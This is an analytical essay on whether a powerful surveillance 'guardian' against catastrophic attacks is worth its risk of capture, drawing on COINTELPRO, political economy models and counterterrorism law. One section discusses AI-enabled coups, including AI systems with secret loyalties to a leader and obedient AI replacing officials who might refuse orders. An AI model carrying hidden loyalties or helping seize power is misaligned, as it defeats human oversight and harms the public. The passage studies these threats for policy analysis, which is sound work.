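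COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was a set of secret FBI operations against American political groups from 1956 to 1971. The US Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found that the FBI had carried out more than 2,000 such operations. They first targeted the Communist Party, and later the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, Black nationalists, and the student-led New Left. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and stirred up violence between rival groups. In a related campaign in 1964, the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from bugged hotel rooms, with a letter that he read as urging him to kill himself. The committee also found that the FBI had once listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

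The FBI had plenty of formal overseers. The committee found that the program began partly because Supreme Court rulings had made it harder to move openly against communists. Secret disruption avoided the courts because it produced no prosecution for a judge to examine. Attorneys general heard partial accounts at most, and Congress rarely asked about the program. J. Edgar Hoover had run the Bureau since 1924, and many politicians feared what was in his files.

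On March 8, 1971, eight activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole its files and sent copies to newspapers. Hoover shut the program down the following month. The Church Committee's findings led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a special court to approve national-security wiretaps. More recently, the FBI has misused data gathered under that law. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organization Forethought, cites the act as an example of how a scandal can open the way to legislation.

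The United States corrected much of this abuse, which is evidence that repression by a guardian need not become permanent. But the correction began when eight people burgled an FBI office. A guardian able to catch a few people secretly preparing a pathogen could also have caught the burglars while they were planning, so the strength needed to stop an attack might have kept COINTELPRO hidden.

### Who would carry out the orders?

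At the Stasi's ratio of staff to population, watching 8 billion people would take about 44 million full-time officers. The High-tech Panopticon could operate with about 740,000 if each tag raised one alert a year. The smaller staff would save a great deal of money, but there would also be over 40 million fewer people who might leak, stall or refuse.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about whole governments. Even dictators now depend on other people, but they would no longer need to if AI systems that obeyed them could run the army and the bureaucracy. In a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group might exploit this. A leader could replace officials with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone helping to build a military system could give it a secret loyalty. A group with sole access to the most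 capable AI could use it to plan a takeover that nobody else was equipped to resist.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview about the report, Davidson distinguishes a military coup from an executive coup, in which a sitting leader removes the limits on their office. An executive coup is the bigger worry with a guardian, because the guardian's head already has lawful command of the system.

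When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something much worse. Its follow-up to the coup report argues that as AI replaces soldiers and civil servants, nobody will be left to refuse. This check on power could start to weaken well before then. In a lecture that LawAI published, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division describes the federal bureaucracy as decentralized and very hard to govern, and thinks today's tools could already change that.

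An online essay, *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, argues that refusal was never as strong a check as people assume. A leader who seizes power from the top needs most officials only to do nothing. If each step is ambiguous enough, resisting looks riskier than going along, and by the time a court rules, the result may be irreversible. To the objection that stable democracies don't have coups, the essay replies that Chile was a stable democracy until 1973, and that many modern leaders have taken control by quasi-legal steps without sending in troops. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar similarly warned about gradual concentration of power as well as sudden coups.

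AI systems could in principle refuse some of these orders. The constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models lists an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of people, including Anthropic itself, among the most catastrophic outcomes. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, notes that the document compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. But a leader whose soldiers refuse has to replace thousands of people, while a government whose AI supplier refuses may need only one new contract. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, and after the company refused its terms, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules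 Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The ruling still lets the Pentagon buy from another company, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite effect, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. A regime can't threaten an AI agent the way it threatens a person, and the agent might break the law or undermine the regime. This doesn't help the public much, since a regime that loses control of its machines hasn't returned control to its citizens. More hopefully, Forethought notes that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they automatically leave records. Other systems can search these records for suspicious behavior, but that helps only if someone outside the guardian can get them.

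### A century of both risks

Nobody knows how likely capture is, but an invented example shows which numbers matter. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.5 percent a year, or 39 percent over a century (1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>). Suppose also that a guardian cuts the yearly chance of attack to 0.1 percent, or about 10 percent over the century, but adds a 0.2 percent yearly chance of capture, or about 18 percent over the century. The guardian then lowers the risk of attack by about 30 percentage points and adds an 18-point risk of capture, so it is worth having if the average capture is less than about 1.65 times as bad as the attack.

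That average includes both temporary and permanent captures. The table shows how many captures could be permanent before the guardian stopped being worthwhile, if a temporary capture is a tenth as bad as the attack.

| How bad a permanent capture is, compared with the attack | Largest acceptable share of captures that are permanent |
|---|---|
| Twice as bad | 81% |
| 10 times as bad | 16% |
| 100 times as bad | 1.5% |

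Reasonable people could disagree by a factor of a hundred about how bad permanent capture would be, and by nearly as much about how likely a capture is to be permanent, so the answer depends mainly on those two judgments. The yearly risks matter less. The break-even figure falls from 1.65 to 0.9 if the risk of capture doubles, rises to 3.1 if that risk halves, and falls to 0.95 if the risk of attack halves both with and without the guardian.

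The answer also depends on what the attack would do. If it would kill everyone, anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is no worse than extinction should accept this guardian even if every capture is permanent. If it would kill 15 percent of people and the survivors could rebuild, the lower rows of the table are more plausible.

Caplan's guesses suggest roughly what share of captures might be permanent. His 25 percent for a world with one country, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 3 percent per century. If the total risk of capture is 18 percent, about one capture in six would be permanent, which is almost exactly the limit in the middle row. His 0.1 percent for a world that keeps its independent countries implies about one in 1,800, well below the limit in every row. By these numbers, a national guardian is much less likely than a global one to be captured permanently, but it can't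 stop a pathogen released abroad.

### Building it before the panic

So far the comparison assumes that a society that declines to build a guardian never gets one. The same example can test Bostrom's reply that such a society might build a worse one in a panic. Suppose that after the first catastrophic attack, a society without a guardian always builds a hasty one, with a 1 percent yearly chance of capture, five times the careful guardian's rate. Because the attack may come late in the century or never, the total chance of capture over the century is about 15 percent, slightly less than the careful guardian's 18 percent. Bostrom's reply works in this example only if the hasty guardian's yearly chance of capture is more than about six times the careful one's.

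The reply depends heavily on how easily people panic, and is stronger if smaller shocks can cause the panic. If a frightening but survivable attack has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a hasty guardian always follows the first one, the chance of capture over the century is about 26 percent.

These figures also hold only if the careful guardian stays careful, even after an attack. In discussing "turnkey totalitarianism", Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's argument against relying on this. Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in every home, which officials switch on only with a warrant and use properly for many years. The system would be hard to dismantle, and sooner or later it might pass to people who misused it out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment. COINTELPRO supports this worry, because the FBI went from targeting the Communist Party to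 targeting the student left in only 12 years.

A society could also prepare the rules without building the system. Forethought expects that a crisis would prompt any government-led AI project, and that the people designing it in a hurry would use whatever plans already existed. So it wants someone to draft a plan now, with outside audits, a governing board drawn from several institutions and powers that expire. The same could work for a guardian. A draft leaves no working system for anyone to capture, and it might make a guardian built in a hurry less dangerous. But Bostrom fears there might be only hours or days to act, which is too little time to build a working surveillance network, so a draft helps only against threats that leave enough time to build one.

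## Weingast's dilemma and the narrow corridor

A guardian that starts out careful will stay careful only if its officials have some reason to obey their limits once they have the power to ignore them. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem in states, usually focusing on property rather than catastrophe. Weingast's (1995) dilemma is that a government strong enough to protect property rights is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. Writing limits into a constitution doesn't solve this by itself, because the government commands the people who would have to enforce them.

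### Limits that officials want to keep

Weingast answers that limits last when officials do better by keeping them than by breaking them. Federalism can create this incentive if regional governments control most economic policy within a common market. A region that confiscates wealth then loses businesses, workers and tax revenue to its neighbors. He credits this arrangement with much of the economic rise of 18th-century England and the 19th-century United States, and with China's growth after its market reforms. An earlier version, *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast 1992), compared China's reforms with the Soviet Union's and attributed part of China's success to its political foundations.

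Federalism of this kind protects investors because they can leave. The ability to leave is less useful as a check on a guardian, because plotters can leave too. If regions competed to offer the lightest surveillance, a group preparing a pathogen would choose the region with the least.

Something must also stop the central government from abolishing the regions' powers. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem. Officials can't stay in power if enough citizens resist them together, but each group will resist only if it expects the others to join in.

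In an invented example, officials can seize 3 units of wealth from either of two groups. Resisting costs each group 1 and works only if both do it. If the officials rob only group A, group B saves 1 by not resisting. But B may need A's help later. With that help, B could spend 1 to save 3, a gain of 2, so it should pay 1 to help A now if it thinks it is more likely than not to be next. The officials can make B less willing to help by giving it a share of what they take from A. If they expect both groups to resist, however, they have no reason to rob either, and neither group has to pay to resist.

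The groups also have to agree on what counts as a violation. Weingast's main historical case is England's Glorious Revolution. Charles II weakened the Whigs with Tory support. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The settlement that followed listed things a monarch could no longer do, so both parties would recognize the next violation.

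Guardians usually act against small and unpopular groups, so most people can reasonably expect never to be targeted. Few other Americans would have defended the Communist Party, COINTELPRO's first target. People also can't unite against something they haven't noticed.

Officials inside the government may notice violations. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that well-publicized human rights laws affect whether administrators expect each other to obey orders to violate rights. An administrator who thinks everyone else will refuse can refuse more safely. This could restrain even a secret agency, but only while the agency needs many people to do its work.

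### Disorder against dictatorship

In *The New Comparative Economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) draw Weingast's dilemma as a curve. The vertical axis measures what society loses to *disorder*, meaning harm that private people do to each other, such as murder, theft and fraud. The horizontal axis measures what it loses to *dictatorship*, meaning harm that the state and its agents do, such as murder and confiscation. The curve, which they call the institutional possibility frontier, shows the least disorder a society can have at each level of dictatorship. It slopes downward because giving the state more power reduces disorder but leaves more room for abuse.

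They illustrate it with four ways of controlling business, in order of increasing state power: relying on firms' concern for their reputations, letting victims sue, having a regulator set and enforce rules, and having the state own the firms. Police forces and armies are near the dictatorship end because private control of them would bring too much disorder.

Both losses are measured in the same units, so the best point on the curve is the one with the smallest total loss. Both kinds of loss remain at that point, and a little more state power would reduce losses from disorder by exactly as much as it increased losses from dictatorship.

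Moving along the curve trades one loss for the other, while shifting the whole curve can reduce both. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that losses from disorder equal 100 divided by losses from dictatorship:

| Situation | Loss from dictatorship | Loss from disorder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best point on the original curve | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Same curve, with a more powerful state | 20 | 5 | 25 |
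| Best point after a new weapon quadruples disorder at every level of state power | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Best point after better institutions cut disorder to a quarter at every level | 5 | 5 | 10 |

After the new weapon arrives, the society should accept twice as much dictatorship, and it will still suffer twice as much disorder. Djankov and colleagues think something like this happened in the United States after the Civil War. Railroads and giant firms injured more people and could overwhelm or bribe the courts, so between 1887 and 1917 reformers turned to regulators. The reforms could have succeeded even if disorder was worse afterwards than in the mid-19th century.

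But whether a more dangerous world calls for a stronger state depends on how much order a little more power would add. In the United States around 1900, they argue, it added a lot. In many poor countries it adds little because officials abuse regulations so heavily, so those countries should regulate less even though they suffer more disorder. By the same reasoning, a country with a corrupt security service might be better off with a weak guardian even if it faces a serious threat.

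A society's "civic capital", roughly its people's ability to cooperate, determines where the curve lies. Education and land reform can improve civic capital, but only over the medium term. A new weapon could push the curve outward much faster. Narrower protections, such as screening DNA orders, also shift the curve, because they reduce the danger without giving anyone much power over the public.

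The smooth curve may be a poor guide to catastrophes because its largest gains in order come from the first increases in state power. If one released pathogen could kill billions and many people wanted to release one, a guardian that stopped half of the attempts would achieve almost nothing. The gains would come only once the guardian was very strong. The best choice might then be either a very strong guardian or hardly any, because a moderate one could have most of the drawbacks and few of the benefits. This problem mostly goes away if there are only a few attackers.

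The curve also leaves out whether a society can move back. Djankov and colleagues apply it to Peru under President Alberto Fujimori, who destroyed the Shining Path guerrillas and restored economic growth. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran his intelligence service, bribed judges, politicians and people in the media, and recorded the deals on tape. The tapes that later came out implicated more than 100 members of the elite. Djankov and colleagues judge that the move toward dictatorship was "probably efficient", given how bad Peru's options were, and point out that Fujimori eventually lost power. But Montesinos was bribing the people who could have moved Peru back. A society that picks the best point on the curve may be unable to move to another later because its guardian has prevented it.

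### Too weak as well as too strong

Acemoglu (2005), in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, models a ruler who cares only about personal consumption but can invest in public goods such as roads and courts. Citizens decide how much to invest in their own work. They can hide income from the tax collector at a cost, which limits how much the ruler can take.

Citizens don't invest if the ruler can take everything, and the ruler doesn't invest if there will be no future revenue to collect. Output is zero in both cases and peaks somewhere between them. For example, if public and private investment matter equally for production and the cost of public goods rises with the square of the amount, output is highest when the ruler can take a third of income. The ruler would prefer to take half, and the citizens would prefer to give up a quarter. The result is similar when citizens can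 limit the ruler by removing them from office, because a ruler who expects to lose office soon has little reason to invest.

This suggests one way a guardian could be too weak. A director who expects to lose the job in the next scandal may not spend years building a laboratory network that would become useful only under a successor.

But in the 1990s, governments with tighter constraints on their leaders collected a larger share of national income, which neither version of the model explains. Acemoglu therefore adds a "consensually-strong state", in which citizens can easily remove the ruler but tolerate high taxes as long as enough of the money goes into public goods. The ruler accepts this because staying in office is worth more than one large theft. In this case, making the ruler easier to remove increases public investment. Both sides have to be patient, and citizens have to trust that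 removal will work.

A guardian built on this pattern would have a large budget and wide reach, and the public could still dismiss its leaders, which is roughly the combination that the dilemma rules out. The weak point in applying the model to a guardian is that the model's citizens can see what their taxes buy, such as a road. A year without an attack may mean that the guardian is excellent or that nobody tried, and the guardian's own officials may be the only people who know which.

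### The narrow corridor

In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) go further and argue that a strong society makes the state stronger. Their model is a contest between an elite that controls the state and everyone else, whom they call society. The state's capacity is *s* and society's is *x*, each between 0 and 1. Society's capacity is its ability to organize, through assemblies, strikes, parties or armed revolt. Each side chooses how much to invest in its own capacity, which decays without upkeep.

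The two sides then fight over the economy's whole income. The elite wins if *s* exceeds *x* plus a random amount for luck. A little more capacity is most valuable when the sides are level, because it is then most likely to decide the result. If one side is far ahead, extra capacity rarely changes who wins, so both sides invest less. Building capacity from a very low level also costs more, since a state must pay to set up a tax office before it can collect its first tax. A side that falls far behind therefore tends to stop investing.

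Some invented numbers show why the checked state ends up stronger. Suppose another unit of capacity is worth 1 when the sides are level, 0.85 when the gap between them is a quarter, and 0.5 when the gap is a half, and that keeping up existing capacity costs 0.5 at the margin. Two sides that stay level keep building until both reach the maximum of 1. A ruler who faces no organized society stops at 0.5, because more capacity is no longer worth its cost. Where each society ends up depends on where it starts:

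| Outcome | Starting balance | State's final capacity | Society's final capacity | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Despotic state | State far ahead | Middling | None | Prussia |
| Weak state | Society far ahead | None | Middling | Montenegro |
| Inclusive state | Roughly even | Highest | Highest | Switzerland |

If both sides care enough about the future, the inclusive state is the only stable outcome, wherever they start. Acemoglu and Robinson think impatience is more realistic, because elite families die out and rivals conquer states. A real chance of catastrophe every year would presumably make people less patient too, so this hopeful result is least likely to hold in the world that most needs a guardian.

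The three cases are meant to show that small early differences can lead to very different states. In 1291, men from three Swiss cantons swore to defend each other and to accept no judge who had bought the office or came from outside. Their combined forces beat the Habsburgs in 1315, and the confederation grew over the following centuries. In Brandenburg-Prussia, the Elector Frederick William negotiated a tax grant in 1653 that let his own officials collect the money. He used the money to start a bureaucracy, then taxed without the consent of the Estates, the assemblies that had approved taxes until then. By 1659 he had intimidated or arrested their leading activists, and the Estates had retreated to local affairs. Montenegro's clans resisted any central government. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, several clans revolted, and a member of one of these clans assassinated him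 in 1860.

War affected these societies differently. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the Habsburg threat led the Swiss cantons to unite without losing their assemblies, while the Thirty Years' War pushed Prussia into despotism. Montenegro fought the Ottomans continually but still didn't build a state. A threat can strengthen a state while leaving the checks on it intact, or it can destroy those checks, depending on how well organized society was beforehand.

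The evidence that Switzerland ended up with more capacity than Prussia is thin. The main measure is tax revenue as a share of national income, which was about 5 percent in Prussia in 1860. The Swiss central government collected only about 1.8 percent. Acemoglu and Robinson could not find figures for the cantons, so they estimated a Swiss total of about 10 percent from how much larger local taxes were than federal ones in 1965 and 2018. That estimate may well be right, but the claim that Switzerland had twice Prussia's capacity depends on data from more than a century later.

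Their 2019 book, *The Narrow Corridor*, extends the same account to much more of world history. Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and a *shackled Leviathan* is a capable state that an organized society holds in check. The *narrow corridor* is the range of balance between state and society in which such a state can develop. The two stay in it only by continuing to compete, which the book calls the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

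In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, the economist Avinash Dixit (2021) admires the book's scope but argues that "state" and "society" are too crude as categories and that each needs breaking down into its parts. He also argues that the book should address examples that go against its thesis. Breaking down the categories matters a good deal for a guardian, because many of its checks are other parts of the state. A judge who refuses a warrant, for example, is not "society" in any ordinary sense. Parts of society may also provide little check, as when a citizens' militia supports the secret police.

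McCloskey, in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, objects that the book is too favorable to big government and too mechanical. She argues that it treats necessary conditions as sufficient and plays down ideas, especially liberalism. If she is right, two countries with equally strong societies could treat a guardian very differently because their people hold different beliefs about liberty. Reddy (2025), in *Why Nobelists Fail*, complains that historians and social scientists had already written a great deal about institutions, power and property before Acemoglu, Robinson and their coauthor Simon Johnson. That complaint is about credit and doesn't make the theory less likely to be true.

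The theory is also hard to test, because nobody measured the balance between state and society in 1600. Acemoglu and Robinson have to judge from the history that it was "plausible" that Prussia began in or near the corridor, and a starting balance that fits is easy to find once the outcome is known. They do make predictions that could fail, such as that China will find it very hard to become an inclusive state, because the longer a society remains despotic, the harder it is to escape despotism.

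### Would a shackled guardian stop catastrophes?

If the result applied to guardians, it would undercut the dilemma, because checks would make a guardian better at its job in the long run. Three differences between building a state and stopping a plot make it doubtful that the result applies.

One problem is time. Switzerland took more than five centuries to go from the oath of 1291 to a modern central state, but a single missed attack might end civilization. Suppose plotters make one attempt a year. An unchecked guardian stops 95 percent of attempts and never improves. A checked one starts at 80 percent and halves its failure rate every ten years. After 20 years, the checked guardian will have let through three attacks on average, and the unchecked one will have let through one. The checked guardian catches up only after about 80 years, when each will have let through about four, so its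 improvement would probably come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

The best reply is that a country that has already spent centuries in the corridor, like today's rich democracies, can start building a checked guardian from the capable police forces, laboratories and courts it already has. The 80 percent in the example is invented, and a checked guardian that also started at 95 percent would never be behind. The contest model also gives a reason to distrust the quick alternative, because a sudden increase in state power can push a society out of the corridor. If two societies are equally well organized, the one with the stronger state is in more danger. A country with strong courts, parties and newspapers could survive emergency powers that might become permanent where those institutions are weaker.

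Another difference is in what "capacity" means, since a state that is good at taxing people may not be good at catching them. By a military measure, despotic Prussia looks very capable. After 1733, it put at least a quarter of its male population on its recruitment rolls, and its armies beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. In the contest model, the elite builds capacity to defeat society. In the basic version, total income is the same however much capacity either side has, so the extra capacity does the public no good. A state competing with its citizens might become excellent at monitoring protesters without getting any better at finding a hidden laboratory.

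Checks could still plausibly improve detection. In an appendix to the model, both kinds of capacity can raise income, and taxing people requires knowing where they live and what they earn, which also helps in finding them. Acemoglu and Robinson add that feudal lords controlled Prussia's local courts, and that the resulting lack of cooperation kept the state from carrying out many of its policies. Police often depend on relatives, colleagues and shopkeepers who report something odd, and people may be readier to report it to officials they trust. But the tax figures don't show that checks improve detection. Evidence from terrorism and from armies is a better test because it is closer to the guardian's task.

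The last difficulty applies to a global guardian. The contest model requires an organized society that can push back, but elections, newspapers and strikes barely exist on a world scale. Society's strength, *x* in the model, would therefore start near zero, which is where Prussia ended up. Federalism would not help either, because nobody could move out of the guardian's jurisdiction.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, by Hadfield and Weingast, gives some reason for hope. They argue that a legal order doesn't need a central authority to punish offenders. Ordinary participants can punish a violator by refusing to deal with it or by damaging its reputation, as medieval merchants did to rulers and traders who cheated them. This requires an institution to state publicly what counts as a violation, using rules that are stable, open, clear and general. Otherwise participants won't know whether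 others see the same offense. A global guardian could publish rules about whom it may detain and what it may do with people's data while keeping its methods of detection secret.

The participants would probably be national governments. They are far better organized than the world's citizens, and they could withhold money, data and police cooperation from a guardian that broke its rules. That threat is credible as long as the guardian depends on their help, but Bostrom's guardian must be able to override any state that refuses to cooperate. An institution that can force a government to allow searches for plotters can also force it to keep paying, so Weingast's dilemma recurs with states in place of citizens.

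## Do legal limits weaken security? Models and cross-country evidence

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, American lawyers and political scientists argued over whether legal limits on the executive made it harder to stop terrorists. In *Terror in the Balance*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007) argued that the government should have wide latitude in an emergency and that judges shouldn't second-guess it.

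### The frontier between security and liberty

Replacing some bad policies can improve both security and liberty. Once a government has replaced all such policies, it is on a frontier where it can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. Vermeule (2014) calls this the trade-off thesis in *Security and Liberty*. The frontier resembles the curve that Djankov and colleagues drew between disorder and dictatorship.

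Posner and Vermeule think that a rational, well-functioning government will already be on the security-liberty frontier when an emergency begins. It will give up liberty as long as the added security is worth more, and restore liberty afterwards. Judges have less information and expertise, so they see no reason to expect courts to choose better. They conclude that courts should uphold emergency measures that have any rational basis, which in practice means nearly all of them.

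Excerpts in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) include Posner and Vermeule's answers to the usual objections. Frightened officials may overreact, but fear can also overcome inertia, and judges get frightened too. Majorities may push the burdens onto minorities, but the same theory would allow a majority to demand too much liberty. Emergency powers may outlast the emergency, but they find no evidence of this pattern in the history of American security policy.

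COINTELPRO fits that last claim poorly, because the FBI expanded its targets well beyond the Communist Party. But public exposure did end the program.

Their definition of a well-functioning government also assumes away much of the problem. Such a government makes no systematic mistakes and cares about everyone's welfare, so it never abuses its powers. They add that judges could do little about a worse government. Even if that is right, legislatures, inspectors and voters can also check a guardian.

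### Rules for people in a hurry

When the legal scholar Stephen Holmes's daughter was in a coma after a fall, two nurses came to give her a blood transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from her chart. Then they swapped and did it again. *In Case of Emergency* (Holmes 2009) explains that the nurses spent precious seconds on this because people under pressure make predictable and sometimes fatal mistakes. It also describes a five-step checklist for intensive care units in Michigan, where bloodstream infections fell by two thirds within three months of its introduction.

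Holmes argues that defenders of executive discretion confuse urgent threats with new ones. An urgent threat leaves no time to think, so people need rules they have already practiced. Nuclear terrorism is a new threat, but it will last for decades, which leaves time to consult. It calls for rules about how to decide, like getting a second opinion before major surgery. A government can set a procedure for detention without charge in advance, even if it can't predict whom it will need to detain.

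Holmes also thinks that talk of balancing liberty against security hides the most important choices, which are between one danger and another. If FBI agents chase every flimsy tip, they have less time for the promising ones. If an intelligence agency rejects Arabic speakers because they have relatives abroad, it may keep out a spy, but it will also struggle to understand its enemy. He argues that the Bush administration ignored such tradeoffs when it invaded Iraq, and that a 1 percent chance that Saddam Hussein would give al-Qaeda a weapon of mass destruction couldn't justify putting 70 percent of the country's security resources into Iraq. Secrecy and speed may help a government carry out a policy, but in his view they usually make it worse at choosing one.

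Posner and Vermeule could accept most of this. The nurses were following their own profession's protocol, and nobody outside the hospital had to approve the transfusion. A guardian could likewise write good rules for itself and still answer to no one. Holmes's hand-washing example is the best reply. Medical staff know they should wash their hands but don't do it reliably when it is left up to them, so hospitals allow no exceptions. A president who can drop a rule whenever it becomes inconvenient is likely to be unreliable in much the same way.

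Outsiders can also impose bad rules. Holmes reports a surgeon's complaint that a federal office had outlawed the Michigan checklist for violating informed-consent rules. Holmes's argument therefore supports well-designed limits but leaves open whether judges and legislators are likely to design them well.

### Why less privacy can mean more attacks

The political scientist Tiberiu Dragu gives a different reason to doubt that governments end up on the frontier. In *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?* (2011), he models a terrorist organization that chooses how much effort to put into an attack and an antiterrorist agency that chooses how much to put into stopping it. Effort uses up resources on both sides. Privacy makes an attack easier to prepare and harder to look for.

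Reducing privacy therefore makes the terrorists do less. An agency that expects less terrorist activity gains less from each hour of searching, so it has a reason to search less. But reducing privacy also makes searching easier, which gives the agency a reason to search more. An attack can become more or less likely, depending on which effect is larger.

A numerical example makes this easier to see. Its equations come from Dragu (2017), in *The Moral Hazard of Terrorism Prevention*, a later paper about free-speech protections, which affect only the terrorists' costs. Let *t* be the terrorists' effort and *s* the agency's, each between 0 and 1:

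- The chance of a successful attack is *P* = *t*(1 − *s*).
- The agency's payoff is 1 − *P* − *s*²/2.
- The terrorists' payoff is *P* − *kt*²/2, where *k* is higher when legal protections are weaker.

The agency does best by setting *s* equal to *t*, and the terrorists do best by setting *t* equal to (1 − *s*)/*k*. Both conditions hold when each side's effort is 1/(1 + *k*).

| Legal protections | *k* | Effort by each side | Chance of attack | Agency's payoff |
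|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.25 | 0.80 | 16% | 0.52 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.63 |
| Weak | 3 | 0.25 | 19% | 0.78 |

Weakening protections from strong to moderate cuts the terrorists' effort by more than a third, but the agency relaxes so much that attacks become more likely. The risk of an attack falls below its original 16 percent only if *k* rises above 4, which is 16 times its starting value.

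The agency's payoff rises at every step anyway, because it saves effort. Dragu proves that the agency always wants less privacy, even when the change makes an attack more likely. This is a problem for Posner and Vermeule's argument that courts should defer to the executive because of its expertise, since the executive's experts may sincerely want to prevent attacks and still give biased advice about privacy. Dragu's result doesn't refute the trade-off thesis itself, since a policy that reduces both privacy and security is by definition not on the frontier.

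The result holds only if nobody can make the agency work harder. Suppose overseers could hold its effort at 0.8 while protections fell from strong to moderate. The terrorists would then cut their effort to 0.2, and the chance of an attack would drop from 16 percent to 4 percent. In this example, new powers improve security only if somebody outside the agency makes sure it keeps using them.

The 2017 paper looks at what happens when everyone expects the government to restrict speech after an attack. France did this in January 2015 after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and within three weeks prosecutors had brought 150 cases against people accused of defending or glorifying terrorism. If an attack will make the agency's job easier, the agency loses less when one happens. In Dragu's example, this raises the chance of the first attack from 25 to 29 percent.

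Few security chiefs would probably welcome an attack, and they probably care far more about keeping their jobs than about having easier work later. But the effect is relevant to any plan to expand a guardian's powers automatically after a disaster.

### Why an executive may be too harsh

*The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (Dragu and Polborn, 2014) shows how elections can fail to make leaders choose the policies that best prevent attacks, even when the executive wants to stop terrorism. Voters who punish leaders for attacks give them a reason to choose those policies. If that were always enough, legal limits could only weaken security.

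Their model has an elected executive, a voter, and a community whose members might notice a plot. The executive chooses how harsh to be, *s*, through measures such as surveillance and coercive interrogation. The community chooses how much to help, *i*, for instance by reporting suspicious behavior. Both reduce the chance of an attack, *p*. In simplified form, each side tries to keep a total as low as possible:

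- Executive: *p* × (*A* + *QR*) + the cost of *s*
- Community: *p* × *D*(*s*) + the cost of *i*

*A* is how much the executive minds an attack, *R* is the value of staying in office, and *Q* is how much an attack reduces the chance of re-election. *D* is how much the community cares about preventing an attack, and it falls as the government gets harsher.

The government keeps its methods secret, so the community decides how much to help based on how harsh it expects the government to be. An executive that quietly held back would get no extra help. The executive therefore treats the community's help as fixed and acts more harshly than it would if it could make a believable promise of restraint.

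In an invented example, harshness (*s*) runs from 0 to 10. The chance of an attack is 60 percent with no harshness and no community help. Each point of harshness removes 3 percentage points. Community help removes another 30 − 0.3*s*² points, so it reduces the risk less as harshness rises. The chance of an attack is then 30 − 3*s* + 0.3*s*² percent.

| Harshness | Removed by harshness | Removed by community help | Chance of attack |
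|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 30 points | 30% |
| 5 | 15 points | 22.5 points | 22.5% |
| 10 | 30 points | 0 points | 30% |

If the executive's disutility from harshness rises with the square of harshness, doubling its stake in preventing an attack, *A* + *QR*, doubles the harshness it chooses. An executive that would have chosen 5 now chooses 10. This leaves voters less secure, even though they had demanded more security. A legal limit of 5 would have kept the risk at 22.5 percent.

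The limit works only if the community believes the government will obey it. In an earlier version of the paper, Dragu and Polborn (2009) wrote that the government would find it hard to commit itself without something like effective judicial review. This answers part of Posner and Vermeule's case for deference. A court doesn't need to know more about terrorism than the executive does, because its main contribution is to make the government's promise credible. Somebody still has to set the limit sensibly, because in the example a ban on all harsh measures is as bad as having no limit.

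Dragu and Polborn's general proof is also weaker than it may sound. They show that some limit lets the executive prevent terrorism "more effectively", but they judge effectiveness by the effort required as well as the chance of an attack. A limit can pass that test by saving effort while making an attack slightly more likely. In AJPS's *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism*, a summary for general readers, they write that explicit legal limits always increase security. The article itself proves the narrower claim that when voters demand more security, the best adjustment of the limit won't let the risk rise. For ordinary terrorism the difference may be small, but a guardian against catastrophe can't accept a higher risk to save effort.

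### Evidence from many countries

Good evidence supports the model's assumption about voters. Dragu and Polborn cite a study by Gassebner and colleagues of more than 800 elections in 115 countries between 1968 and 2002. Terrorist attacks that killed or injured at least one person raised the probability of a change of government by 20.3 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for attacks that hurt nobody.

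The assumption about communities has support too. Surveys of Muslim minorities in the United States and Britain found that people's willingness to help depended mainly on whether they saw counterterrorism as legitimate. Studies of Israel, the United Kingdom, Spain, France, Italy and India have found that repression can make terrorism worse, and so have some cross-country comparisons. This is at most indirect evidence for legal limits, since a government may avoid repression without a court or legislature forcing it to.

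Comparisons of the rule of law itself provide more direct evidence. Dragu and Polborn cite work by Abrahms (2007), Choi (2010), and Findley and Young (2011) that links the rule of law to better terrorism prevention. Dragu and Polborn give the direction of the relationship but not its size, so their summary doesn't show how much security a country would lose by weakening its checks.

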